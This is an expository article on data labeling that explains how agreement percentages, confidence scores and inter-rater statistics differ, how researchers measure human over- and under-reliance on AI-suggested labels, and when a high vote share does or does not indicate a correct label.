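# Agreement Percentages and Reliance on AI Suggestions: Following the Number or Checking the Content

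## Labels, agreement percentages and reliance on AI suggestions

Data labeling means assigning categories, such as "spam" or "not spam", to items like sentences, photographs or medical records. Developers use labeled items to train AI systems to label items that no person has looked at. They also evaluate AI systems by counting how often their answers match the labels, so a wrong label can cause a correct answer to be counted as an error.

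Organisations often give the same item to several labelers because any one of them may make mistakes. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (2023) calls this practice "crowd agreement": several people label an item independently, and a fixed strategy resolves any differences. A common strategy is to use the majority label, the one most labelers chose. In *Reliance and Automation for Human-AI Collaborative Data Labeling Conflict Resolution*, Brachman, Ashktorab and colleagues (2022) write that resolving such conflicts is the norm in many companies, that the work is slow and costly, and that automated tools fall back on the majority label because it is often correct. Some projects instead discard every item on which labelers disagreed. *Fast and Automatic Visual Label Conflict Resolution* calls this workaround popular but wasteful. Discarding these items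 presumably also removes the harder ones from the dataset.

AI systems have begun to suggest labels. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021) describes an early interface in which a model ranked the possible labels by probability and the labeler saw only the top five unless she asked for the rest. The designers already worried that labelers would rely too much on the ranking. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) examines a process in which a model proposes a label with a confidence score for every item, and a person verifies only some of the labels. The test tasks include classifying news articles as left, center or right.

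In a hypothetical example, five labelers judge the sentence "The Danube flows through Vienna, Budapest and Prague." Four choose "accurate" and one chooses "inaccurate". An AI system suggests "accurate", and the screen shows "80% chose this" beside the suggestion. A reviewer must accept the label or change it. She can decide in a second with a rule such as "accept anything from 75% up", which uses a single cue and doesn't require her to examine the sentence. Psychologists call this kind of rule a heuristic, or shortcut. Or she can check the content by reading the whole sentence and noticing, or looking up, that Prague stands on the Vltava. The suggested label is wrong, although four of the five labelers chose it, perhaps because the first two cities are right.

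### Four percentages that look alike

An "80%" on a labeling screen can mean different things, because it may come from a count of labelers, a count of model outputs, a comparison over a whole dataset or a record of the user's own behavior.

In the Danube case, the agreement percentage is the share of labelers who chose a given label for one item. Forty labelers out of fifty would produce the same percentage as four out of five, but with five labelers, one person changing their label moves it to 60% or 100%. The share is also easy to mistake for the rate at which labelers agree with each other. Five labelers form ten pairs, and when they split four to one, only six of those pairs agree, so the pairwise rate is 60% even though 80% of the labelers chose the same label.

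A percentage of models, or of repeated runs of one model, looks the same on the screen. Someone may put the Danube sentence to five different models and count their answers, or put it to one large language model (LLM) ten times. LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the answers can vary, and eight "accurate" out of ten again makes 80%. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, count repeated sampling among the promising ways to estimate how uncertain an LLM is, but add that reliable estimates remain hard to get. Ten runs of one model share the same training and gaps, so if the model has absorbed the idea that Prague lies on the Danube, it may well answer "accurate" all ten times.

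Confidence scores add to the confusion because a reviewer could easily mistake one for the result of a poll. In the text tasks of *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, an LLM outputs a probability that its own label is correct. An "80%" next to a suggestion is therefore the LLM's own estimate, not a count of votes or runs.

Agreement over a whole dataset is a different sort of quantity, since it describes the labelers and the task and is silent on any one item. Its simplest form is the raw percentage: the share of items to which two labelers gave the same label. Raw agreement flatters labelers when one label is much more frequent than the other, and for this reason researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

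κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the two labelers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportions of each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two labelers each call 90 of the same 100 sentences accurate and 10 inaccurate, and they give the same label to 84 of them. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for a shared "accurate", plus 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for a shared "inaccurate"). Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each labeler had split the sentences evenly between the two labels, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. A project manager can learn a good deal from these figures about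 whether the instructions are clear, but they give the reviewer of the Danube sentence no information about Prague. Even a dataset with a kappa of 0.9 can contain items on which both labelers made the same mistake.

The remaining percentage is the rate at which a user has agreed with the AI so far. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight of them report this "agreement fraction", the share of all decisions that match the AI's advice. Eight report a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the AI's answer. Neither fraction accounts for whether the AI was right.

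The agreement fraction also counts coincidence as reliance, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. A reviewer whose own judgments happen to match the AI's on 80 of 100 sentences has agreed with it 80% of the time, even if she never looked at its suggestions. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) found a version of this problem in medicine. In *Under what influence*, they analyzed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 practitioners who read heart traces, X-rays, MRI scans and endoscopy images with AI support. Agreement between practitioners and AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied a great deal between the four settings and was largest for X-rays. In the MRI study, practitioners tended to stay with their own first reading, which reduced any benefit they might have gained from the AI.

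### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

A reviewer can accept a suggested label or reject it, and the label can be right or wrong. That makes four outcomes.

| | Suggested label is right | Suggested label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts it** | appropriate reliance | over-reliance |
| **Reviewer rejects it** | under-reliance | appropriate reliance |

Accepting "accurate" for the Danube sentence is over-reliance. The opposite error is under-reliance. For example, the sentence "Reno, Nevada, lies west of Los Angeles" is true, though most people think Reno is east of Los Angeles. If an AI suggests "accurate", the screen shows "40% chose this", and the reviewer rejects the suggestion because of that figure, she has under-relied. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right suggestions and rejecting the wrong ones, which nobody can do consistently without some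 way of telling them apart.

All of these terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, and people can follow advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts her bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is her best option. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people accepted. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 also collected subjective ratings of trust, confidence or the usefulness of the advice. They judged that such ratings do not show whether a person relied on the AI when they should have.

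The table also depends on someone knowing which label is right. A map is enough to check the Danube label, but the right label for a news article's political leaning is less clear. There, *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* counts an error whenever the model's label differs from a human's reference label, so "right" means matching another person's label. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have developed measures of reliance mostly on classification tasks with a fixed correct answer, and that the output of generative AI often has none. Findings about over-reliance are therefore firmest for labels that, like the Danube one, have a fixed correct answer. It is also unclear whether accepting a well-supported label that later proves wrong is a mistake or a sound decision with a bad result.

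### Measuring reliance with a first and a final answer

Counting the four outcomes gives an error rate but doesn't show how the errors came about. If the reviewer accepts "accurate" for the Danube sentence, the AI may have talked her out of a correct judgment, or she may have already believed that Prague is on the Danube. Schemmer and colleagues consider this difference important, especially ethically, and built their measures around it. They borrowed a procedure from older research on how people take advice from other people, in which the user answers alone, sees the AI's advice, then answers again. Without the first answer, nobody can tell whether the user followed the AI or would have given the same answer anyway.

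With both answers on record, two ratios follow. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, looks at the cases in which the user was first wrong and the AI was right:

RAIR = (cases in which the user switches to the AI's right answer) / (all cases in which the user was first wrong and the AI right)

Relative self-reliance, or RSR, looks at the cases in which the user was first right and the AI was wrong:

RSR = (cases in which the user holds to her own right answer) / (all cases in which the user was first right and the AI wrong)

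Suppose a reviewer labels 100 sentences. On 20 of them, her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. She switches to the AI's answer on 12, so her RAIR is 60%. On another 10, her first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. She keeps her answer on 7, so her RSR is 70%. The other 70 sentences, where her first answer and the AI's were both right or both wrong, count toward neither figure.

That exclusion changes what counts as over-reliance. Ten of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review use the older definition, which requires only the advice and the final answer, and ten use the newer definition, the pair of ratios. The other two use a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that keeps every combination and sorts them by whether the user's response to the AI helped or harmed. The older and newer definitions sort the eight possible combinations as follows.

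| User's first answer | AI's suggestion | Final answer | Older definition | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | under-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | over-reliance |
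| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted |

The narrower count is better for studying influence, but the top row matters as much as any other to someone who needs a clean dataset, because a wrong label does the same damage whether the AI caused the error or confirmed it. A labeling team could have an excellent RSR and still let through many wrong labels, all from cases where the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake.

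Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI adviser was a fairly simple text classifier with 86% accuracy. Each participant judged 16 reviews. They chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. This design shows how people respond to bad advice, but not how often they would encounter it. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that most influenced it.

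Among those who saw only the verdict, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. This means that people gave up a wrong answer for a right one in about 30% of the relevant cases, and a right answer for a wrong one in about 28%. Because they switched at nearly the same rate whether the AI was right or wrong, the high RSR may reflect only a general reluctance to change their answers, though Schemmer and colleagues read it as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice and rely on themselves. Consistent with general reluctance, the group's accuracy did not improve with the advice, going from 55.50% to 53.94%.

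The group with highlighted words had a higher RAIR, at 38.87% (p = 0.05), but its RSR of 69.45% did not differ significantly from the other group's. The gap between justified and unjustified switching was therefore about eight points, compared with about one and a half without highlighting. With highlighting, accuracy rose from 53.85% before the advice to 56.30% after it. These effects are small, participants could barely do the task, and each person's ratios are based on a handful of reviews.

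A high value on one ratio is easy to get. Someone who always adopts the AI's answer has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never does has the reverse. Other experiments show the two ratios moving in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR by somewhere between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that listed features, and lowered RSR by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. People followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports a similar trade-off with time. Participants who took longer over a decision were more likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice, but also more likely to keep a wrong answer against right advice, so time spent may not be a reliable sign of careful checking.

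Overall appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and by 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

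### How much people rely and how well they discriminate

Two users, Anna and Ben, work through the same 100 items in a task with two possible labels. The AI is right on 80 of the items. Anna and Ben each accept 80 suggestions and reject 20, so both have an 80% agreement rate with the AI.

Anna accepts 64 right suggestions and 16 wrong ones, and rejects 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones. Since there are only two labels, rejecting a wrong suggestion gives her the right label, so she ends with 64 + 4 = 68 correct labels. Ben accepts 76 right suggestions and 4 wrong ones, rejects the other 16 wrong ones, and ends with 76 + 16 = 92. Accepting every suggestion without looking would have given either of them 80 correct labels, so Anna's effort made the dataset worse.

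Anna and Ben differed in which suggestions they accepted. Anna accepted 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, as she would have on average by accepting 80% of suggestions at random. Ben accepted 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Anna's problem is that she did not separate right suggestions from wrong ones, so telling her that she trusts the AI too much or too little would not address it.

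Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this distinction into a measure in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They started from a contradiction in the research. When people with AI support do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, the natural conclusion is that they rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition of reliance to the same data often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which the definition labels as relying too much. In their view, the usual definition conflates knowing how often the AI is right with using the details of a case to work out whether it is right this time.

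Their reliance level leaves correctness aside. It is the probability that the user ends with the AI's label, given that her own label was different. They then compare her score with three others, all of which belong to an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the user's own answer and the AI's:

- R₀, the baseline, is the score from always following the AI or always following the user's own answer, whichever is better.
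- R, the benchmark, is the best score that anyone could expect from using all the information in each case.
- R_m is the best score open to someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as this user did, but who picks the occasions perfectly.

With B for the score that the user really achieved, the shortfall from the benchmark splits in two:

reliance loss = (R − R_m) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (R_m − B) / (R − R₀)

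The divisor, R − R₀, is the most that combining the person and the AI could improve on the better of the two alone. A total loss of 1 therefore means the user did no better than that baseline, and a loss above 1 means she did worse.

The formulas apply only to items on which the user's own answer differs from the AI's, so we assume that this is true of all 100 items above and that each item contains enough information to determine its label. The baseline is then 80 and the benchmark 100. A third user, Clara, accepts only 60 suggestions, all of them correct, and a fourth accepts all 100.

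| User | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct labels | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 64 | 16 | 68 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Ben | 76 | 4 | 92 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Clara | 60 | 0 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | 1 | 0 |

Anna and Ben accept the AI's labels as often as an ideal user would, and their entire loss comes from choosing the wrong labels to accept. Clara never accepts a wrong label, but she rejects so many correct ones that her result is the same as if she had accepted every label.

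The remedies differ. Someone who misjudges how often the AI is right may only need to see its track record. Someone who knows the track record but does not work through the case may need a better incentive, a clearer display of the evidence, or an interface step that makes them think before they can accept a suggestion (cognitive forcing). Guo and colleagues concede that in practice a measure aimed at one loss will probably affect the other too.

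Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. The re-analysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. If that holds more widely, warnings to trust AI less would recover only a small part of the lost accuracy, and recovering the larger part would depend on giving people a way to tell good suggestions from bad. The main calculation may exaggerate what people failed to notice, because it sets a high benchmark by treating each case as if it fully revealed which answer was right. However,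 a coarser calculation, designed to err in the other direction, led to the same conclusions.

The re-analysis of a study by Lai and Tan, again on fake hotel reviews, gives less support for checking. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only slightly from also using their judgment. One result also favored showing numbers, since people who saw the AI's overall accuracy discriminated better than people who saw a heatmap of important words. This was presumably because the accuracy figure was evidence of whether the AI was right, while the heatmap showed only how it had reached its answer.

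The third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some gave their own prediction before they saw the AI's. According to Guo and colleagues, this brought the amount they relied on the AI closer to the ideal level but left them slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. Asking for a first answer therefore seems to change how people use the advice. This is a problem for measuring reliance, because RAIR and RSR require a first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review ask for one in at least some of their conditions. A reviewer who sees "80% chose this" as soon as the item opens has not given a first answer, and her reliance may well be worse than those experiments suggest.

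### The argument for checking the content

The argument for checking each item instead of following the percentage depends on five premises. Evidence can count against any of them, and the fifth follows from the fourth only if reviewers can find the information and use it, as Ben did but Anna did not.

1. The agreement percentage is an imperfect guide to a single item. Four labelers out of five can overlook the same wrong word.
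2. People treat the percentage as a better guide than it is.
3. So they accept wrong labels that come with a high percentage and reject right labels that come with a low one.
4. The item, together with the evidence for its label, holds information that the percentage lacks.
5. So checking the content gives better labels than following the percentage does, at an acceptable cost in time and effort.

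## When a high percentage means a correct label

Premise 1 is that the agreement percentage is an imperfect guide to a single item. It fails for the Danube sentence, but a reviewer can't tell from one case how often an "80%" will mislead her. She can calculate this exactly if labelers make their mistakes independently. Real labelers' mistakes often aren't independent, and there are some items that most of them get wrong, so the calculation is mainly useful as a baseline.

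### What a vote is worth when labelers err independently

Suppose a task has two labels, "accurate" and "inaccurate", and each is equally likely to be right before anyone votes. Each of n labelers independently picks the right label with probability p. Of these, k choose "accurate" and the other n − k choose "inaccurate".

If "accurate" is right, then k labelers got it right and n − k got it wrong, and the probability of exactly those votes is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). If "inaccurate" is right, the probability of the same votes is (1 − p)^k × p^(n − k). The ratio of these two probabilities gives the odds that "accurate" is right:

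odds = (p / (1 − p))^(2k − n)

A label's lead is the number of votes for it minus the number against it. If labelers are right 70% of the time, each vote of lead multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A 4–1 vote has a lead of three, so the odds are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which means the label has a 93% chance of being right.

| Vote | Percentage on the screen | Lead | Chance of being right if p = 0.7 | Chance of being right if p = 0.6 |
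|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–6 | 57% | 2 | 84% | 69% |
| 2–0 | 100% | 2 | 84% | 69% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 3 | 93% | 77% |
| 5–0 | 100% | 5 | 99% | 88% |
| 8–2 | 80% | 6 | over 99% | 92% |

Votes of 4–1 and 8–2 both appear as 80%. With p = 0.7, about 7 in 100 labels with a 4–1 vote are wrong, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 with an 8–2 vote. Votes of 8–6 and 2–0 are equally good evidence because both have a lead of two, although they appear as 57% and 100%. A reviewer who sees only the percentage can't work out the lead, because she doesn't know how many people voted.

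The formula also assumes that both labels were equally likely at the start. If only one email in ten is spam, the odds of 12.7 from a 4–1 vote for "spam" must be multiplied by 1/9, which lowers the chance that the label is right to 59%. A 4–1 vote for "not spam" would be right 99% of the time. So an "80%" is less reliable beside a rare label than beside a common one.

None of these results has to match the percentage on the screen. A percentage is calibrated if items marked 80% are right 80% of the time. A vote share can be calibrated, as one fact-checking AI's is, but the only way to establish that is to compare the AI's answers with known ones.

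### Larger panels are more reliable and look more divided

The jury theorem, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, concerns the probability, before anyone has voted, that the majority will be right. If voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, this probability rises toward 1 as the group grows. When each voter has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of fifteen 95% of the time. The theorem is a good reason to pay several labelers for one item, or to ask an LLM the same question many times and keep its most frequent answer.

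Those figures are averages over every possible vote. Once the votes are in, the margin matters more. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 84% of the time when they split 8–6, so it is reasonable to trust a narrow majority less.

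They mainly study a side effect of the theorem. As a panel grows, its majority becomes more reliable, but the panel also becomes more likely to look divided, which they define as having at least two advisers on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel is divided on about 61% of questions. With less accurate advisers, a divided panel can become more likely than a correct majority. This first happens at 14 advisers if each is right 70% of the time, and at 6 if each is right 60% of the time.

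It never happens if each adviser's accuracy, p, is at least 80%. (This is not the share of votes.) As the number of advisers n grows, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))^n, and the chance of a panel with no more than one dissenter shrinks roughly like p^n. The two rates are equal when p = 4(1 − p), which puts the boundary at p = 0.8.

In a large panel of independent labelers, the share of votes for the right label approaches p, the accuracy of a single labeler. If p = 0.7, a hundred labelers typically split about 70 to 30, but their majority label is wrong less than once in 10,000 items. Someone who reads that "70%" as a 30% chance of error will reject many right labels. Sasahara and colleagues recommend that systems tell users how much disagreement to expect, though their results are mathematical and they have not tested the advice on people.

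### Items that mislead most labelers

Condorcet's theorem also implies that if each labeler is more likely to be wrong than right on an item, adding labelers makes the majority less accurate. With p = 0.4, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of fifteen only 21%. The sentence about Reno and Los Angeles is probably such an item. At the same p, the formula gives a label with a 4–1 vote about a 23% chance of being right, and one with an 8–2 vote about 8%.

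The split alone doesn't show whether the majority is likely to be correct. Five labelers with p = 0.4 produce 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes exactly as often as five labelers with p = 0.6, but their majority is wrong more often than it is right.

A dataset usually contains both ordinary and misleading items. Suppose 90% of the items are ordinary, and labelers are right 80% of the time on those and 30% of the time on the misleading ones. If every item were ordinary, a 4–1 majority would be right 98% of the time. With the misleading items included, it is right 90% of the time, and about six in seven of the wrong 4–1 majorities are on misleading items. Majorities of five labelers are right on 86% of this dataset. Much larger panels level off at about 90%, because they get nearly every ordinary item right and nearly every misleading item wrong.

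Repeated runs of one LLM have the same limit. Sasahara and colleagues note that runs with a fixed prompt and settings are independent draws, so the mathematics applies exactly. But p is then the probability that this particular model gets this item right. If p is only 0.05, as it may be for the Danube sentence, running the model another ninety times will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

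A team can estimate how accurate its labelers are by including items with known answers. Sun, Kotek and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Human-Labeled Data through Dynamic Automatic Conflict Resolution*, describe a way to estimate label noise without known answers, using inconsistencies between labeling projects, and report up to 20–30% less error than with other common strategies. Such estimates are averages over many items. They may be good enough for a production system that accepts every label above a confidence threshold, but a reviewer can't use them to determine whether the sentence in front of her is one of the misleading ones.

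### Why labelers make the same mistakes

If five labelers all copy their answer from one source that is right 70% of the time, their 5–0 vote counts as one vote, and the label has a 70% chance of being right. If five equally accurate labelers had agreed independently, the chance would be 99%. A 4–1 vote in which the fifth labeler made a mistake while copying counts for little more than one vote. If four labelers copied and the fifth worked alone with equal accuracy, the 4–1 vote is one opinion against another, and the label has a 50% chance of being right.

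Even occasional copying makes a unanimous vote much less reliable. Suppose that five labelers with p = 0.7 work independently on four items in five and all copy the same source on the fifth. A 5–0 vote is then right only 82% of the time, because many of the unanimous votes come from copying. A 4–1 vote is still right 93% of the time, since in this example labelers can disagree only when they work independently. Here a unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than a 4–1 vote, an effect that earlier researchers called the "paradox of unanimity".

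Labelers can make the same errors without copying each other, and AI models may do so because they learned from similar data. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini on eye charts in which the letter E faces left, right, up or down. Every model read the chart of ordinary right-facing E's well. In the models' faster mode, 73% of Grok's errors and 59% of Gemini's were answers of "right". Wasif and colleagues think the models fall back on the orientation most common in their training images, which is plausible, though they did not test it.

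A model's agreement with itself was also a poor sign of accuracy. On charts where all the letters faced the same way, the models in fast mode gave every letter the same label in 96–100% of trials, but overall accuracy in that mode ranged from 43% to 97%. Gemini had the lowest accuracy, and its 96% consistency would have passed any check based only on stable answers.

Instructions can also push people toward the same answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), a review of how researchers handle disagreement between labelers, describes a study in which people judged photographs of clothing. They were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that the same outfit had the features the code prohibited. In another study in the review, detailed instructions increased agreement among people judging translations. They may have judged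 better, or they may only have applied the same rule. If the rule is wrong for an item, everyone who follows it will make the same error.

AI suggestions are a third common cause, and the most relevant to a reviewer who sees a suggested label next to a percentage. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to tag quotes from recorded community conversations. The main experiment used 200 quotes from New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, with 20 possible tags, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people tagged each quote. Some participants worked unaided, and others saw tags suggested by GPT-4, either as text or as highlighted options in the form.

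| People out of five who gave the tag | GPT-4's tags that reached this level, unaided | With GPT-4's tags shown |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 | 40% | 81–87% |
| at least 4 | 24% | 56–65% |
| all 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting the tags produced the highest rate of unanimity, 38%. People who had not seen GPT-4's tags unanimously supported only 8% of them, so roughly four in five of the unanimous votes on highlighted tags were probably due to the suggestion. Some results also changed in substance, such as the tag "basing decisions on data", which went from 4 quotes to 19 when people saw GPT-4's tags as text.

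The people who saw suggestions were no faster, but they reported more confidence in their answers. GPT-4's average F1 score also rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. F1 combines how many of the right tags a model finds with how many of its tags are right. The suggestions weren't necessarily wrong, since the task was subjective and people working alone often disagreed. But a later reviewer who sees "100% chose this" beside GPT-4's tag would reasonably think that five people and an AI support it, when much of that agreement may come from the AI alone.

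### How well agreement has tracked correctness

Shared errors do much more damage in some tasks than in others. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that favors following the percentage, in which 34 LLMs answered 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. The most popular answer was right on 153 questions and wrong on 16. The median share of models choosing it was 88% when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. Some published figures for the smaller of the two question sets cannot be correct, because they give the most popular of five options a median share of only 15%. The larger set, with 104 questions, shows a similar contrast, 85% against 58%.

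Among the answers that at least 80% of the models chose, only one was wrong. At least half of the 169 questions had a majority share of 85% or more, so a reviewer who accepted every answer with at least 80% agreement would have accepted at least 85 answers and made one error. Few people could match that accuracy by checking radiology questions themselves.

The models' errors were still far from independent. On average, 74% of the models got a question right. If each model had a 74% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, the expected number of wrong majorities in the whole set would be less than one. There were 16, presumably because some questions misled many models.

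For each question, Farajiamiri and colleagues then gave all the models the same report, drawn from a radiology reference work. The median majority share rose from 85% to 97%, and the average share of models with the right answer rose from 74% to 81%. The majority label, however, was right on 149 questions, four fewer than before. That drop could easily be chance, but the majority label did not become more accurate as agreement rose. Confident shared errors, in which at least 80% of the models chose the same wrong answer, rose from one to three.

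People in a different experiment often agreed with each other but were mostly wrong. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people read the step-by-step reasoning that AI models had written for simple math problems. For each of 50 questions, they had to pick which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. The researchers found the right answer by deleting each earlier sentence in turn and checking whether the model then wrote something different.

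Individuals were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But on 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, far more often than guessing could explain. The most common answer was right on only 40% of these questions, and the figure was the same when Levy and colleagues lowered the required agreement to 30% of participants, so stronger agreement didn't improve accuracy. People seem to have read the text in the same way, but the model did not work that way.

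The majority was still better than the average individual, and 25 questions are too few for a precise estimate. The task was also much stranger than most labeling. The contrast with radiology still fits the formula, because the typical radiology model was usually right and the typical reader of AI reasoning was usually wrong, a difference that a percentage on the screen would not show.

A result from the study of eye-test charts seems to favor consensus much more strongly. Wasif and colleagues took the most common answer for each letter across all models, modes and operators, then measured how often each model agreed with it in the fast and the slower, "thinking" modes. Across these eight combinations of model and mode, agreement with the consensus correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (r = 0.998). GPT in fast mode, for example, agreed with the consensus on 97.2% of letters and was right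 on 97.0%, while the figures for Gemini were 44.2% and 43.0%.

This is evidence about whole models. If the consensus is right on most letters, a model that often departs from it must often be wrong, so agreement with it can rank models without an answer key. But a reviewer judging a single letter needs to know whether the consensus is wrong on that letter, and agreement doesn't show this. Wasif and colleagues add that each model helped form the consensus it was compared with, which slightly inflates the match, and that a bias shared by the models would carry over into the consensus.

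### Items without a single right label

Everything so far assumes that each item has a right label. Fleisig and colleagues argue that many do not, either because the instructions leave the question open or because reasonable people who understand the question can still disagree. People disagree over whether a joke is offensive, but also over seemingly factual labels, such as whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird".

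Experts can also disagree. In the radiology study, three radiologists rated how serious the consequences of each wrong answer would be for a patient, as low, moderate or high. The questions had settled answers, but the radiologists agreed on severity hardly more than they would have by chance, with a score of 0.02 on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

For such items, neither p nor the chance that a label is right has any meaning. The percentage at best estimates what share of some population would choose the label. A vote of four out of five gives a poor estimate. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 96%, and with 40 out of 50 it would still be 67% to 89%. Labelers are rarely a random sample. Fleisig and colleagues report that US workers on Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for small online tasks, are younger and more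 often white than the general population, and that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with white labelers.

A majority label also discards the view of the minority, who may know more. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a labeler who belongs to the community a text is about and understands its context better than the other labelers. Her label will differ from the average, and a project manager who treats disagreement as error may discard her label or drop her from the project. But the review concedes that keeping every dissenting label would also keep spam and careless answers. One remedy it mentions is to include a few items so clear that no careful person could disagree about them.

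In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), workers tried to resolve labeling disagreements through discussion. In groups of three with one dissenter, they debated whether a text was sarcastic, or whether it expressed a particular relation between a person and a place. They could then keep their label, switch, or call the case irresolvable. They also chose reasons for the disagreement from a list that included missing context, a fuzzy definition, personal taste, and details that other people could easily miss. Whether a group could resolve a case depended partly on why its members disagreed and how good the discussion was.

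The labels "accurate" for the Danube sentence and "sarcastic" for a product review can both have a 4–1 vote. The dissenter on the Danube sentence may have noticed the error about Prague, and a careful reviewer can confirm that she was right. The dissenter on the product review may simply have a different sense of humor. Rereading the review can show whether the label fits the project's definition of sarcasm, but if the definition leaves the case open, more checking won't produce a single right label.

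## Why people follow the number

According to premise 2, reviewers give the percentage more weight than it deserves. If they didn't, its imperfections would do little harm. Researchers have explained this kind of behavior in three ways. Some think people rely on mental shortcuts, often without noticing. Others think people weigh the effort of checking against the expected benefit. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues think simple rules usually work well, and that errors come from applying a good rule in the wrong setting. These explanations overlap, but they suggest different ways to improve a labeling screen.

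### The rule that consensus implies correctness

Dual-process theories divide thinking into two kinds, which Daniel Kahneman popularized as System 1 (fast, automatic and intuitive) and System 2 (slow, deliberate and effortful). People usually get a first answer from System 1 and turn to System 2 only if they notice a conflict or feel unsure. A reviewer who sees "80% chose this" beside the Danube sentence has an answer at once and may not feel the doubt that would make her recheck the third city.

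The psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed a related theory, the heuristic-systematic model, to explain how people respond to persuasive messages. People process a message systematically when they examine its content, and heuristically when they apply a simple rule to a cue, such as who wrote it. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) give "consensus implies correctness" as an example of such a rule. They add that people differ in how much they trust a given rule, and that a rule can influence someone's judgment without their intent or awareness.

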